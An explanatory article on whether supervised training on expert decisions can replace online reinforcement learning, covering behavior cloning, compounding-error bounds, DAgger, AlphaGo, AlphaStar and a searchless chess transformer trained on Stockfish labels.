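# Can supervised pretraining on optimal decisions replace online reinforcement learning?

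## Learning from expert decisions and learning by trial and error

A program that makes a sequence of decisions, such as a driving system, a game player or a chatbot, can learn to make them in two ways. In imitation learning, it trains on a record of a competent decision-maker's choices until it predicts them well. The simplest form of imitation learning is ordinary supervised learning, which fits a model to examples labeled with the right answer. In reinforcement learning, the program acts, receives a score for what follows, and shifts toward the choices that scored better.

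Imitation is usually easier to run than reinforcement learning, which needs a score and many attempts, some of them bad. But reinforcement learning can find behavior that nobody demonstrated. The question is therefore when supervised training on good decisions, done before the program acts for itself, can replace reinforcement learning from new attempts, and what the recorded decisions must contain for that to work.

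### A car in a lane

In an invented example, a car must stay in its lane for 100 steps. The lane is divided into five narrow strips, and gusts of wind sometimes push the car one strip over. The *state* is the information the controller uses to make a decision, here the strip the car is in. The *action* is to steer left, straight or right. After each action, the controller receives a *reward* of 1 if the car is still in the lane and 0 if it has left. Leaving the lane ends the drive. One drive is an *episode*, and the number of decisions in a full episode is the *horizon*, here H = 100.

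A *policy*, written π, gives the probability of each action in each state. One policy might steer left with probability 0.9 in the far-right strip. The value of a policy is its expected total reward,

J(π) = E[r₁ + r₂ + … + r₁₀₀],

where the average runs over drives that π itself produces. The *expert* is the person, planner or trained model whose decisions the learner copies. *Regret* is the reward lost by comparison. If the expert averages 99 and the learner 81, the learner's regret is 18. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, define regret against the expert in this way and do not assume that the expert is optimal. Other authors measure against the best possible policy. If the best policy in that wind averages 99.5, the same learner has a regret of 18.5.

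Most of the difficulty comes from the *state distribution* of a policy, which is how often each state occurs while that policy is in control. Suppose the expert spends 90 of the 100 steps in the middle strip, 10 in the two strips next to it, and none at the edges. A sloppier driver on the same road might spend 30 steps at the edges. Each action helps determine the next state, so two policies in the same car produce different data. In labeling photographs, by contrast, a wrong label on one picture doesn't affect which picture comes next.

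Real lane-keeping systems have the same structure but richer states. According to the *Survey of Deep Reinforcement Learning for Motion Planning of Autonomous Vehicles* (2020), the state is either the car's sideways position and angle or the image from a front camera, and the reward almost always depends on the distance from the center line. Language models also have this structure. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model Post-Training*, treat the prompt plus the text written so far as the state and the next token (a word or piece of a word) as the action, so the horizon is the length of the answer.

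### Three training procedures

In *behavior cloning* the expert drives, and a recorder stores each state s with the action a that the expert took there. The training algorithm then adjusts the model to make the recorded actions probable, which means minimizing

L(π) = −Σ log π(a | s)

over all the recorded pairs. After that the model drives alone. The expert chose the training states by driving through them, and the signal is the expert's action. No reward enters at any point.

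In the lane example, the recording holds many pairs from the three inner strips and none from the edges. The sum has no terms for the edge strips, so the model's action there depends on how it extrapolates. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of learning in robots and other machines, notes that a slightly misaligned grasp, for example, can lead a robot to observations that no demonstration contained. A low error on the recorded pairs therefore does not guarantee success in use, and small mistakes may compound over a long horizon.

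The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) presents inverse reinforcement learning as an alternative to cloning. This method infers a reward that would explain the demonstrations, then looks for a policy that maximizes it. It avoids direct copying but still requires a search for a policy.

In *online reinforcement learning* the current policy drives, usually with some randomness so that it tries different actions. The algorithm records states, actions and rewards, updates the policy, and sends the new policy out to drive again. Levine, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning*, set out a basic form of the update. Leaving out the discounting of later rewards, it moves the policy in the direction

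E[Σ ∇log π(a | s) · A(s, a)],

where A(s, a) estimates how much better the total reward turned out after action a than it usually does from state s. Behavior cloning moves the policy along Σ ∇log π(a | s), which looks nearly the same. There are two differences. The pairs in the cloning sum come from the expert's drives, while those in the reinforcement learning sum come from the learner's own. And cloning gives every recorded action the same weight, while reinforcement learning weights each action by how well it worked out, with a negative weight for actions that did worse than usual. A car that drifts to the edge during training thereby collects data at the edge, along with rewards that show which way of steering got it back.

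Kendall, Hawke and colleagues (2018), in *Learning to Drive in a Day*, used trial and error to train a real two-seater electric car to follow a 250-meter stretch of private road. The state was a camera image with the car's speed and steering angle, the action was a steering angle and a target speed, and the reward was forward speed until the safety driver took over. Driving straight ahead at constant speed led to an intervention about every 23 meters. The best version of their system, which first compressed the camera image, drove the whole route without intervention after 11 training episodes, or about 15 minutes. A version that used the raw image took 35 episodes and 37 minutes, and still needed one intervention in the test. These times don't include the team's earlier work tuning the learning algorithm in a simulator, where crashes did no damage.

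*Offline reinforcement learning* uses rewards but makes no new attempts. The algorithm receives a fixed set of records, each containing a state, an action, the reward and the next state, and must produce the best policy it can from them. The states in the records depend on who was acting, which may have been an expert, a novice or a mixture of the two. Cloning a mixture would reproduce the novice's swerves as often as they appear in the records, whereas an algorithm that also has the rewards can use those swerves as evidence of what to avoid.

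The drawback is that the algorithm must estimate what would have happened if the recorded driver had acted differently, and it cannot try those actions to find out. Levine and colleagues call these "what if" questions. They also point out that if the records contain no route into a high-reward region, the algorithm may be unable to discover that region.

These procedures involve separate choices about where the training states come from and what signal comes with them. Zhao and colleagues distinguish these two choices for language models. Crossing them gives a fourth combination.

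| | Signal: the expert's choices | Signal: reward |
|---|---|---|
| States from a recording | Behavior cloning | Offline reinforcement learning |
| States the learner reaches itself | Expert corrections; on-policy distillation | Online reinforcement learning |

In on-policy distillation, a student model generates text and a teacher model scores each token. The student trains on its own states, as in reinforcement learning, but a teacher guides it, as in imitation. Supervised fine-tuning, which trains a pretrained language model on written solutions, belongs in the top left cell.

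### What it would mean to substitute

Asking whether copying can replace online reinforcement learning may mean asking whether the copy would earn as much reward. Results about cloning mostly bound regret against the expert instead. A perfect copy of a mediocre driver has zero regret against that driver but is still mediocre at driving.

The choice may also depend on how many attempts, how much computing power or money, or how much danger each method involves. Levine and colleagues give the example of medical treatment, where a half-trained policy cannot be allowed to experiment on patients, so a policy learned from records could be the better choice even if it performs somewhat worse. Foster and colleagues note that imitation removes the need to explore, and that in practice it often needs less data and trains more stably. But these considerations do not always favor imitation. On the short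 road used by Kendall and colleagues, trial and error took only a quarter of an hour.

It is harder for the copy to behave as well in unfamiliar states. Two cars may both average 99 on the test road but respond differently when a passenger knocks the wheel and leaves the car at the edge of the lane. A car trained by online reinforcement learning has probably been in that position before, while a cloned one has not. Kendall and colleagues object to imitation because nobody can collect expert examples for every situation a car may meet. But nobody can collect attempts in every situation either, and a car that has practiced only on dry asphalt has no experience of ice, whichever way it learned.

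### What the data can cover

*Coverage* is how well the training data represent what the learned policy will encounter. Theorists have formal measures of it, but the word refers to at least four different things, and a dataset can have plenty of one and none of another.

The missing edge strips are a failure of state coverage. Action coverage concerns which actions the data include for each state. If every recorded driver in the second strip steered right, the data contain no evidence about steering left from there. This doesn't harm a cloned policy if steering right is correct, but offline reinforcement learning has no other recorded action to compare it with.

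Action coverage is also different from the quality of the behavior that produced the data. Some of the training data in *In-Context Reinforcement Learning From Suboptimal Historical Data* (2026) came from a policy that took the optimal action with a fixed probability at each step and a random action otherwise. The researchers set the probability low enough to keep the average reward below 30 percent of what optimal behavior earns, but the data still contained the best actions. Zhao and colleagues make a similar distinction for language models between reaching a useful state and giving the right next token enough probability once there.

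A policy needs a history when the current state does not give it enough information to choose an action. Suppose the car's steering pulls to one side by an unknown amount. A good policy has to estimate the pull from the last few steps, so its input is a history of actions and their results. In *in-context reinforcement learning*, a model improves at a new task in this way, using its own past attempts as input, with no change to its weights (the adjustable numbers inside the model).

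Training such a model by supervision requires an algorithm that generates histories and an expert that labels them with good actions. *Transformers as Decision Makers* (Lin, Bai and Mei, 2023) treats the two separately, and they can behave very differently. For example, a driver steering at random might produce the history, while an expert who knows the car's true pull labels it. In use, the model's own steering produces the histories, and it may not resemble the random driver's or the expert's.

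Finally, the training data may not cover the tasks the model will face. A dataset from cars that all pull to the left may cover every strip, every action and many histories, and still leave the model unprepared for a car that pulls to the right. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, also distinguishes generalizing across the states of one environment from generalizing across environments, and holds that both matter. Lee, Xie and colleagues (2023), in *Supervised Pretraining Can Learn In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, list states, tasks and histories as three things that can differ between training and use.

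### Where the expert's decisions come from

All of this requires good decisions to record, which people often supply. Demonstrations are especially useful for skills that are hard to put into a formula, and *Physical AI* gives the example of how firmly to grasp a wet cup.

If the rules of the environment are known and the problem is small, a computer can calculate the best action. Murphy describes the standard method, dynamic programming. For the car in the lane, it starts at step 100 and finds the best action in each of the five strips. It then works backward, choosing for each strip at each earlier step the action with the highest sum of immediate reward and expected later reward. With five strips, three actions and 100 steps, this takes 1,500 small calculations, without driving the car. The method is impractical when the states are camera images and nobody can write down the effect of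 every action.

Researchers sometimes know the optimal action because they built the problem. Lee and colleagues trained their Decision-Pretrained Transformer to predict the optimal action from a record of interactions with an unknown task. Some of the training tasks were games with five options whose average payoffs were unknown to the model. The researchers had drawn those averages themselves, so they could label the option with the highest one as correct.

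The remaining source of expert decisions is an earlier run of reinforcement learning, which complicates the comparison. In another experiment, Lee and colleagues chose not to use a ready-made optimal policy to provide labels. They instead trained a separate reinforcement learning agent on each of 80 tasks for 1,000 episodes, a total of 80,000 episodes of trial and error before the supervised training began. They list the need for optimal actions among the limitations of their method. The experts that Foster and colleagues cloned in their control and video-game experiments were also trained by reinforcement learning.

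Developers of large language models now train teachers with reinforcement learning and have a student model copy them, at scale. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes how the Chinese company DeepSeek trained separate experts for areas such as mathematics and coding, each by supervised fine-tuning and then by reinforcement learning, and distilled them into a single model. *Motif 3* (2026), the technical report on another language model, describes seven specialist teachers, six of them trained with reinforcement learning. The developers switched off the environment's rewards while the student learned from these teachers. That last stage contains no reinforcement learning itself, but much of what the student copied exists only because the teachers were trained that way.

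So copying may move trial and error somewhere else without removing it. This can be well worth doing, because a simulated crash does less harm than a real one, and any number of students can benefit from what one teacher learned by failing. But a comparison that counts only the student's training will underestimate how much training imitation required. The same problem arises with human demonstrations, since the recorded driver also learned through practice that no one measured.

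## Compounding errors and expert corrections, 1989 to 2011

The car in the lane had no training data from the edge strips because its expert never drove there. Dean Pomerleau of Carnegie Mellon University encountered this problem in the late 1980s while training a neural network called ALVINN (Autonomous Land Vehicle In a Neural Network) to steer a van.

The first version of ALVINN (Pomerleau, 1989), a neural network that steered a van, learned from computer-generated images instead of a human driver. Its inputs were a 30-by-32-pixel camera image and a coarser image from a laser range finder, and its outputs represented 45 steering directions. Pomerleau thought it would be too difficult to collect real images in enough different conditions, so he wrote a program that drew artificial roads and trained the network on 1,200 of these images. The network then steered the van along a 400-meter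 path through a wooded part of the campus, at half a meter per second in sunny fall weather.

Unlike a recording of a good driver, the artificial roads included examples of recovery. The program varied the van's position relative to the center of the road, and the correct answer was always the curve that would bring the van back to the center a few meters ahead. Pomerleau wanted to use human driving next, and he warned in the same report that accurate driving would not be enough, because the network would also have to see how to return to the center after a mistake.

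### Shifted camera images

Pomerleau (1990) reported in *Rapidly Adapting Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation* that ALVINN could learn by watching a human driver for less than five minutes. This was behavior cloning, with the driver's current steering direction as the label.

Pomerleau, in *Efficient Training of Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation*, identified two problems with naively training a network to copy a human driver. A driver who keeps to the middle of the road never shows the network how to get back there. And a long straight stretch produces so many similar images that the network loses its ability to handle curves and learns to steer straight ahead.

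To supply the missing examples of recovery, Pomerleau's software shifted each camera image sideways to make 14 more, seven in each direction at intervals of 0.25 meters. The outermost images showed roughly how the road would look from 1.75 meters off course. The software also adjusted the driver's steering direction to match each shift. To keep straight roads from dominating the training data, it held a pool of 200 images and replaced 15 at a time, ten that the network already handled well and five chosen at random. After about 50 rounds, the network could drive at up to 20 miles per hour, the van's top speed, on stretches of road it had never seen.

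These data could be produced without anyone driving badly or the network making mistakes on the road. But the extra labels came from geometry rather than from the driver, so the method depends on calculating what the camera would have seen from another position and what a good driver would have done there. This is fairly easy when the van is slightly to one side of the road, but much harder when it is skidding.

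### How errors compound

Ross and Bagnell (2010) formalized the problem in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* by proving that a cloned policy's regret grows at most quadratically with the horizon.

Let ε be the learner's error rate, meaning the probability that it chooses a different action from the expert, averaged over the H steps of the expert's episodes. Each step has a cost between 0 and 1, which for the car in the lane is the reward it fails to collect. If the learner's errors had no effect on later states, it would make about Hε of them per episode. Ross and Bagnell's bound on the regret is H²ε.

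The proof is short if the expert always takes the same action in the same state. *Off-Policy Evaluation via Off-Policy Classification* (2019), a paper on judging policies from recorded data, restates its main steps. Until its first error, the learner has done exactly what the expert would have done, so it meets states as often as the expert does. The probability that the first error comes at step t is therefore at most εₜ, the error rate on the expert's states at that step. Adding these up, the probability of any error during the episode is at most

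ε₁ + ε₂ + … + ε_H = Hε.

After the first error the learner may be in states that no recording contains. The proof allows for the worst case, a cost of 1 at every remaining step, which is at most H in total. Multiplying the probability by the cost gives

regret ≤ Hε × H = H²ε.

With H = 100 and ε = 0.001, the learner makes an error in at most one episode in ten, and an error lowers the episode's return by at most 100, so the regret is at most 10.

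The typical figure may be lower. Rajaraman, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning*, give an informal version in which the learner is equally likely to err at every step and loses everything after an error. With the same numbers, the loss is about 4.9, because late errors leave few steps to lose. The loss still grows nearly quadratically with the horizon, reaching about 18.8 when the horizon doubles to 200.

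The H² factor also depends on how the task counts costs. *Off-Policy Evaluation via Off-Policy Classification* considers tasks that either succeed or fail, with one cost at the end. An error can then add at most 1 to the total cost, so the same reasoning gives a bound of Hε, even though the learner is no less likely to make an error.

### An example that reaches the bound

Ross and Bagnell also constructed a problem in which the regret is as bad as the bound allows. *Disagreement-Regularized Imitation Learning* (Brantley, Sun and Henaff, 2020) describes this problem, which has three states and two actions. Each disagreement with the expert incurs a penalty of 1. Every episode starts in state s₀. The expert's action there leads to s₁, where the expert stays for the rest of the episode, so it never visits s₂.

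Suppose the learner takes the wrong action in s₀ with probability Hε and ends up in s₂, where it chooses the wrong action until the episode ends. It makes no errors in s₁. Since the expert spends only one step out of H in s₀, the learner's average error rate on the expert's states is Hε/H = ε. But with probability Hε it incurs a loss of 1 at every one of the H steps, so its regret is exactly H²ε. In the numerical case, the learner takes the wrong action at all 100 steps in one episode out of ten.

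Rajaraman and colleagues point out that this example assumes a policy with error rate ε, which ordinary behavior cloning would not produce. One recorded episode shows the right action in s₀ and in s₁, and a learner that copies both exactly never enters s₂, so its regret is zero. Brantley and colleagues did see failures when they ran the example, but instead of copying the demonstrations exactly, they drew their cloned policy at random from the policies that were plausible given 1, 5 or 10 demonstrations. Over 500 trials it did well on average but had very high regret in some, especially with few demonstrations.

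The example shows that a low error rate on the expert's states does not by itself guarantee a better bound than H²ε, but it doesn't show that cloning will usually do this badly. Rajaraman and colleagues found stronger evidence for the quadratic bound by counting demonstrations instead of assuming an error rate. With S possible states and N expert episodes, cloning's regret is at most on the order of SH²/N, and in some environments no other way of using the demonstrations does better. In 2024 Foster and colleagues revised the quadratic bound for experts that the learner's model can represent exactly.

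### DAgger

One remedy for a learner that reaches states the expert never visited is to ask the expert what to do in those states. Ross and Bagnell proposed two ways to do this in 2010. The simpler one, which Bagnell explains in *An Invitation to Imitation* (2015), trains a separate policy for every step. The first policy takes the first action, the expert shows what to do in the resulting states, and those examples train the second policy. Each policy then trains on the distribution of states it will meet in use, but a 100-step drive needs 100 policies. The other method, SMILe, gradually replaces the expert with a random mixture of learned policies. Some policies in the mixture are worse than others, which can make the controller unstable.

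Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2011), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, introduced a method that produces a single ordinary policy. They called it DAgger, for Dataset Aggregation. In its basic form it works as follows:

1. Behavior cloning on the expert's own drives gives the first policy.
2. The learned policy drives. For each state it reaches, the expert supplies the action that the expert would have taken. A recorder stores the state with this label, but the car carries out the learner's action.
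3. The new pairs join all the earlier ones, and supervised learning fits a new policy to the whole collection.
4. Steps 2 and 3 repeat, with the newest policy driving each time. At the end, the researchers keep the policy that performs best in validation.

If the first policy drifts into the far-right strip of the lane, the expert labels that strip "left", and those labels are added to the training data. If the next policy goes wrong somewhere else, the expert adds labels there in the next round. Keeping the old data stops the learner from forgetting how to drive in the middle.

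The expert can also control a random share of the steps that shrinks each round. This helps because early policies make many mistakes and may otherwise spend much of their time in states that a better policy would never reach.

### The no-regret argument

Ross and colleagues proved that, under certain conditions, DAgger eventually produces a policy that does well on the states that policy itself visits. This wasn't obvious, because each retrained policy visits different states from the one before. They proved it by treating DAgger as a case of online learning.

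In each round of online learning, an algorithm chooses a policy before it learns how that round will be scored. Here, a policy's score in round i is how often it disagrees with the expert on the states visited by the policy chosen in that round. An algorithm is *no-regret* if, over many rounds, its average score approaches that of the best single policy chosen in hindsight. Regret here is measured against that fixed policy, and is different from the reward lost relative to the expert. Refitting the policy to all the data so far is no-regret if the loss is strongly convex, which roughly means it is shaped like a bowl with no flat parts.

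Let ε_N be the error rate of the best single policy on the states from all N rounds. The score of policy i in round i is its error rate on the states it visits itself. By the no-regret property, the average score of the policies that DAgger produced is at most ε_N plus a remainder that shrinks with more rounds. At least one of the policies must therefore have an error rate on its own states no higher than this bound.

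The result is useful only if ε_N is small. According to Bagnell, either the combined data become too hard for the learner to fit, or one of the policies imitates the expert well while it is in control. The formal guarantee covers models such as linear predictors, though Bagnell reports that the method often works even when the conditions do not strictly hold.

### Recoverability

Turning an error rate into regret also requires knowing how much harm an error does. Ross and colleagues measured this with a quantity u. Suppose the learner takes one action and the expert then controls the rest of the episode. The result may be worse than if the expert had chosen that action too, and u is the largest such difference in any state the learner can reach. A low u means that the expert can recover from whatever the learner does.

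The proof begins with an episode in which the expert takes all H actions. It then hands over the first action to the learner, then the first two, and so on until the learner takes them all. Each handover adds cost only if the learner disagrees with the expert in a state that the learner itself has reached, and then it adds at most u. Summing over the H steps gives

regret ≤ u × H × ε,

where ε is now the error rate on the learner's own states. DAgger's full guarantee uses ε_N for the error rate and adds a constant that does not grow with the horizon, provided that the number of rounds is roughly in proportion to uH.

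For H = 100, ε = 0.001 and u = 1, this comes to 0.1 before adding the constant, against 10 for behavior cloning. The comparison somewhat favors DAgger because the two error rates refer to different states, and the learner's states are more varied and may be harder to fit. If the error rate on them were 0.01, DAgger's figure would be 1, and at an error rate of 0.1 it would be 10, the same as behavior cloning's. The constant may also be larger than 0.1.

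If u is as large as H, the bound uHε becomes H²ε, which is 10 again. This can happen even in the five-strip lane. A wrong turn in the middle loses almost no reward because the expert can steer back, but one at the edge ends the drive and loses all the remaining rewards. Because u is a maximum, it is close to 100 if the learner can reach the edge early in the drive, however rarely it does so. If a tow truck immediately put the car back in the middle after every exit, u would be about 1.

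Rajaraman and colleagues proved a related limit on corrections. In the worst environments, a learner that can query the expert throughout N episodes still has regret on the order of SH²/N, the same as plain cloning. Knowing how the environment responds to each action reduces the regret to the order of SH^1.5/N or less for a deterministic expert. Pomerleau's shifted images relied on similar knowledge.

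### Super Tux Kart and Super Mario

Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on two video games. In Super Tux Kart, a 3D racing game, a person demonstrated how to steer on a track that floats in space. The kart moved at a fixed speed and could fall off at any point. The learner was a linear formula that turned the colors of a 25-by-19-pixel image into a steering angle five times a second. Each of the 20 training rounds added one lap, or about 1,000 examples.

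Behavior cloning did not improve with more training laps, because the laps were nearly all alike. It averaged three or four falls per lap, according to Bagnell. SMILe still fell about twice per lap after 20 rounds. DAgger almost never fell after five rounds and did not fall at all after 15.

Bagnell rules out two other explanations for the failure of cloning. The linear formula could drive the track, as DAgger showed. The cloned policy also had not merely memorized its data, since its error on held-out examples from the expert was close to its training error. It predicted the expert's actions well in states the expert visited, but drove badly in the states it reached itself.

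The game suited DAgger in that it put the kart back in the center of the track after a fall, which limited the harm a single mistake could do.

In Super Mario Bros. the character runs through a randomly generated stage, jumping over gaps and avoiding enemies. The expert was a near-optimal planning program that could read the game's internal state and simulate the future exactly. The learner saw only features of the screen and its own recent actions, and chose which of four buttons to press. Each of 20 rounds added 5,000 examples, and the score was the average distance covered in stages about 4,200 to 4,300 units long.

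Cloning again stopped improving as the data grew. Mario often got stuck against obstacles because the planner always jumped well before reaching them, so its demonstrations included no examples of getting free from right beside one. DAgger collected examples from that position. It reached an average distance of 2,980 in its basic form, and 3,030 when the expert controlled a share of the steps that halved each round. Both results beat SMILe's but fell well short of the end of the stage.

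A third experiment, on handwriting, showed a much smaller benefit from DAgger. The learner read words one letter at a time, with its guess at the previous letter as part of the input. Training with the correct previous letter gave 83.6 percent accuracy, and DAgger gave 85.5 percent. Earlier guesses affected only a small part of the input, since the image of the next letter was the same whatever the learner had guessed. Errors can still compound in sequence prediction. Ross and colleagues cite a 2006 example by Kääriäinen in which a model trained with correct previous outputs then has to use its own, and the expected number of mistakes grows with the square of the sequence length.

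### The price of corrections

Bagnell concludes that "one cannot learn to drive a car simply by watching someone else do it." ALVINN is a partial exception, since it learned from five minutes of watching, but only because Pomerleau could calculate the corrections. Instead of calculated corrections, DAgger needs an expert that is available on demand and can judge states it would not normally enter. A planning program can do this thousands of times, but it is harder for a person, who has to keep naming steering angles for a car that does not follow them.

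The learner must also be able to make mistakes safely. Falling off the track in a racing game loses the learner a few seconds, but the same training round on a real road would need a safety driver, and some of the most useful states to label would be dangerous to visit.

DAgger falls between supervised pretraining and online reinforcement learning because it needs fresh attempts by the learner but uses no reward. The same is true of on-policy distillation in language models.

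DAgger does not use a reward, so it counts all disagreements with the expert equally. *Reinforcement and Imitation Learning via Interactive No-Regret Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2014) illustrates the drawback with a road beside a cliff. Once a car has gone over the edge, the expert only goes straight, which is very easy to imitate. A learner trained only to agree with the expert could therefore learn to drive off the cliff.

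Their solution, AggreVaTe, records costs as well. The learner drives until a random moment and tries an action, then the expert takes over and finishes the episode. Training favors actions after which the expert's remaining cost is low. This can also fail if the expert is much more skilled than the learner can become. If one road is short but runs along a cliff and another is longer but safer, the expert's costs favor the short road, even if no policy available to the learner can stay on it.

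Brantley and colleagues tried instead to avoid consulting the expert after the initial demonstrations. They trained several policies on the same recordings and used the disagreement among them as a penalty, expecting them to agree in familiar states and differ in unfamiliar ones. The learner then made its own attempts, using reinforcement learning to reduce this penalty while it continued to clone the recordings. Across six Atari games, the method beat plain cloning in most comparisons and often matched the expert with only a few demonstrations. However, it avoided further questions to the expert only by bringing back online reinforcement learning, with a reward computed from the demonstrations.

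## Human moves, self-play and a supervised chess player, 2016 to 2024

Games suit this comparison because players have recorded millions of good decisions, and a match shows which of two programs is stronger. Researchers usually report strength as an Elo rating, where a lead of 200 points means winning about 75 percent of games. Ratings earned against different groups of opponents are not directly comparable.

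### AlphaGo and AlphaGo Zero

AlphaGo, DeepMind's program for the board game Go, began with behavior cloning. In *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search*, Silver, Huang and colleagues (2016) trained a network on 30 million positions from an online Go server to predict the human player's next move. It predicted the move correctly in 57.0 percent of held-out positions, compared with 44.4 percent for the best earlier system.

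They then copied its weights into a second network and improved the copy by online reinforcement learning. The second network played against earlier versions of itself, and the update made all its moves in a game more probable if it won and less probable if it lost. The second network won more than 80 percent of its games against the first.

The full program also used Monte Carlo tree search, which explores possible continuations before choosing a move. A policy network guides which moves to explore, and a value network estimates who will win from the positions reached. The cloned policy network worked better in the search than the stronger, reinforcement-trained one. Silver and colleagues think this is because people choose among several promising moves, while reinforcement learning concentrates on a single best one. The value network, however, worked better when trained on the reinforcement-trained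 player's games, so the AlphaGo that beat the European champion Fan Hui 5–0 in 2015 used both imitation and reinforcement learning.

In 2017 DeepMind dropped the human games. AlphaGo Zero, the subject of Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues' *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, started from random weights and the rules. For each move in its games against itself, it ran a search of 1,600 simulated continuations, guided by its current network. The number of times the search tried each move gave a probability π(a). Training then minimized

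(z − v)² − Σ π(a) log p(a),

where p(a) is the network's own probability for move a, v is its prediction of the result and z is the actual result. (A further term, omitted here, keeps the weights small.)

The second part of this formula is behavior cloning, with the search as the expert. Because the search usually finds stronger moves than the network alone, copying it improves the network, and the improved network makes the next search stronger. As in DAgger, the expert labels positions that the program reached in its own games, but DAgger's expert does not improve from round to round. AlphaGo Zero is therefore a reinforcement learning system in which much of the learning is supervised.

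After three days of training, it beat the version of AlphaGo that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol by 100 games to 0.

Silver and colleagues also trained an identical network on human games. It predicted 54.3 percent of the moves in professional games, while AlphaGo Zero's network predicted 49.0 percent. But when each network guided a search, AlphaGo Zero beat the human-trained player within 24 hours of training. According to the paper's detailed results, AlphaGo Zero also predicted the winners of the professional games with less error, 0.177 against 0.207, although the main text states the reverse.

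Among networks trained to copy human moves in 2016, those that predicted the moves more accurately also played better. That no longer held once a network could learn moves that people don't play. However, the human-trained network had learned from amateur games, so the experiment does not show how well a network trained on professional games would have played.

AlphaGo Master used the same learning algorithm as AlphaGo Zero but started from human games and had some hand-designed inputs. A larger version of AlphaGo Zero, trained for 40 days, beat it 89 games to 11, so any early advantage from the human games did not last.

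Even this version of AlphaGo Zero depended heavily on search. Its network had been trained over 29 million games to match the search. Yet the network alone, playing the move to which it assigned the highest probability, had a rating of only 3,055, compared with 5,185 for the full program.

### AlphaStar

StarCraft II, a real-time strategy game, gave a different result. Players take thousands of actions per game, each chosen from about 10²⁶ possibilities, and much of the opponent's activity is hidden. DeepMind's AlphaStar first learned to imitate the play in 971,000 recorded games from the top 22 percent of players, according to *A Comprehensive Review of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Video Games* (2025).

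Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues (2019), in *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, report that the cloned version of AlphaStar reached a rating of 3,699 on the game's official ladder, above 84 percent of human players. They then ran 44 days of reinforcement learning in a league of agents that played one another and their past versions. AlphaStar's final ratings ranged from 5,835 to 6,275, depending on which of the game's three factions it played, and placed it above 99.8 percent of ranked players.

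In a smaller experiment, reinforcement learning without human data scored only 149 on a scale where a bot that does nothing scores 0. Cloning alone scored 936, and reinforcement learning that started from the cloned weights scored 1,020. Adding a penalty for straying from the cloned policy raised this to 1,400, and adding rewards for following strategies from human games raised it to 1,540.

In StarCraft II, imitation alone did much better than reinforcement learning alone, the opposite of the result in Go. Vinyals and colleagues explain that after learning to fight with ground units, an agent gets worse when it first tries air units, and random exploration is very unlikely to find the thousands of correct steps needed to make air units effective. AlphaGo Zero could find better moves by searching from the rules, but AlphaStar had to learn from human games which strategies were worth trying.

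### A chess player without search

AlphaGo and AlphaStar learned to imitate human players before improving on them. In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) instead trained a transformer, the type of network behind large language models, to imitate a chess engine. They labeled positions with Stockfish 16, then the strongest engine, and the transformer learned to reproduce Stockfish's evaluations without searching.

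They took 10 million games from the chess site Lichess and removed duplicate positions, which left about 530 million. Stockfish spent 50 milliseconds on each legal move in each position, estimating the player's chance of winning after that move. This produced 15.3 billion labels. The researchers compared three things that a network could learn to predict:

- For *action values*, the input is a position s and a legal move a, and the target is Stockfish's winning percentage Q(s, a). To play, the network scores every legal move and chooses the highest.
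- For *state values*, the input is a position and the target is the winning percentage V(s) of the player about to move. To play, the program tries each legal move on the board and chooses the one that leaves the opponent with the lowest value.
- For *best moves*, the target is the move with the highest Q(s, a). This is ordinary behavior cloning.

For the first two targets, the network divides the range from 0 to 100 percent into 128 equal bins, predicts a probability for each bin and averages the bin values, weighted by those probabilities.

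The largest model had 270 million parameters (adjustable weights) and learned action values. Ruoss and colleagues entered it in a tournament with Stockfish, AlphaZero and Leela Chess Zero, in which each pair played 400 games. DeepMind's AlphaZero extended AlphaGo Zero's method to chess, and Leela Chess Zero is an open-source engine built on the same principles.

| Player | Source of training | Search during play | Rating | Puzzles solved |
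|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, 270 million parameters | Stockfish labels | No | 2299 | 95.4% |
| AlphaZero, value network | Self-play | No | 1992 | 82.0% |
| AlphaZero | Self-play | Yes | 2470 | 95.6% |
| Leela, policy network | Self-play | No | 2292 | 88.6% |
| Leela, value network | Self-play | No | 2418 | 95.9% |
| Leela | Self-play | Yes | 2858 | 99.6% |
| Stockfish, as used for labeling | Earlier Stockfish evaluations | Yes | 2711 | 99.8% |

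The supervised model was much stronger than AlphaZero's value network alone, although AlphaZero's developers had designed that network to assist a search. Even a version with 9 million parameters, about a third as many as AlphaZero's network, reached an Elo rating of 2025. But the largest model was still rated 412 points below the engine that labeled its data, against which it would score about 9 points in 100 games by the usual Elo formula.

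Larger models did better, but the gains slowed. The rating rose from 2025 to 2259 as the model grew from 9 million to 136 million parameters, then by only 40 points when the size doubled. Larger models also needed more training data. Models with 7 million parameters or more overfitted when trained on 10,000 games, fitting the training positions at the expense of new ones, but not when trained on 100,000 or more. Memorizing positions cannot explain the puzzle results, since only 1.33 percent of the puzzles' starting positions appeared in the training data.

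The model's best-known result is a Lichess rating of 2895, which is at grandmaster level, from 174 fast games against people. In games mostly against other programs, its rating was 2299. To explain the gap, Ruoss and colleagues suggest that people resign lost positions while programs play on, that the two groups' ratings may not be on the same scale, and that programs punish tactical mistakes more severely. Chess masters who reviewed the games found that most of the losses to programs were each due to a single blunder. In the forum thread *Skepticism About DeepMind's "Grandmaster-Level" Chess Without Search*, one commenter called the engine impressive but objected to the grandmaster label.

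The player also had help from Stockfish. When several moves win, their values fall in the same top bin, so the network may switch between plans and never finish the game. Longer games also give it more chances to blunder. Ruoss and colleagues therefore let Stockfish choose among the network's top five moves when both the network and Stockfish scored all five above 99 percent.

### Values for every move, or only the best one

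Suppose that in a chess position, move A gives a 62 percent chance of winning, move B gives 61 percent and move C gives 3 percent. A best-move label identifies A and treats B and C as equally wrong. Action values show that choosing B instead of A lowers the chance of winning by one percentage point, while choosing C lowers it by 59. DAgger's labels also lack this information, and AggreVaTe recorded costs to supply it.

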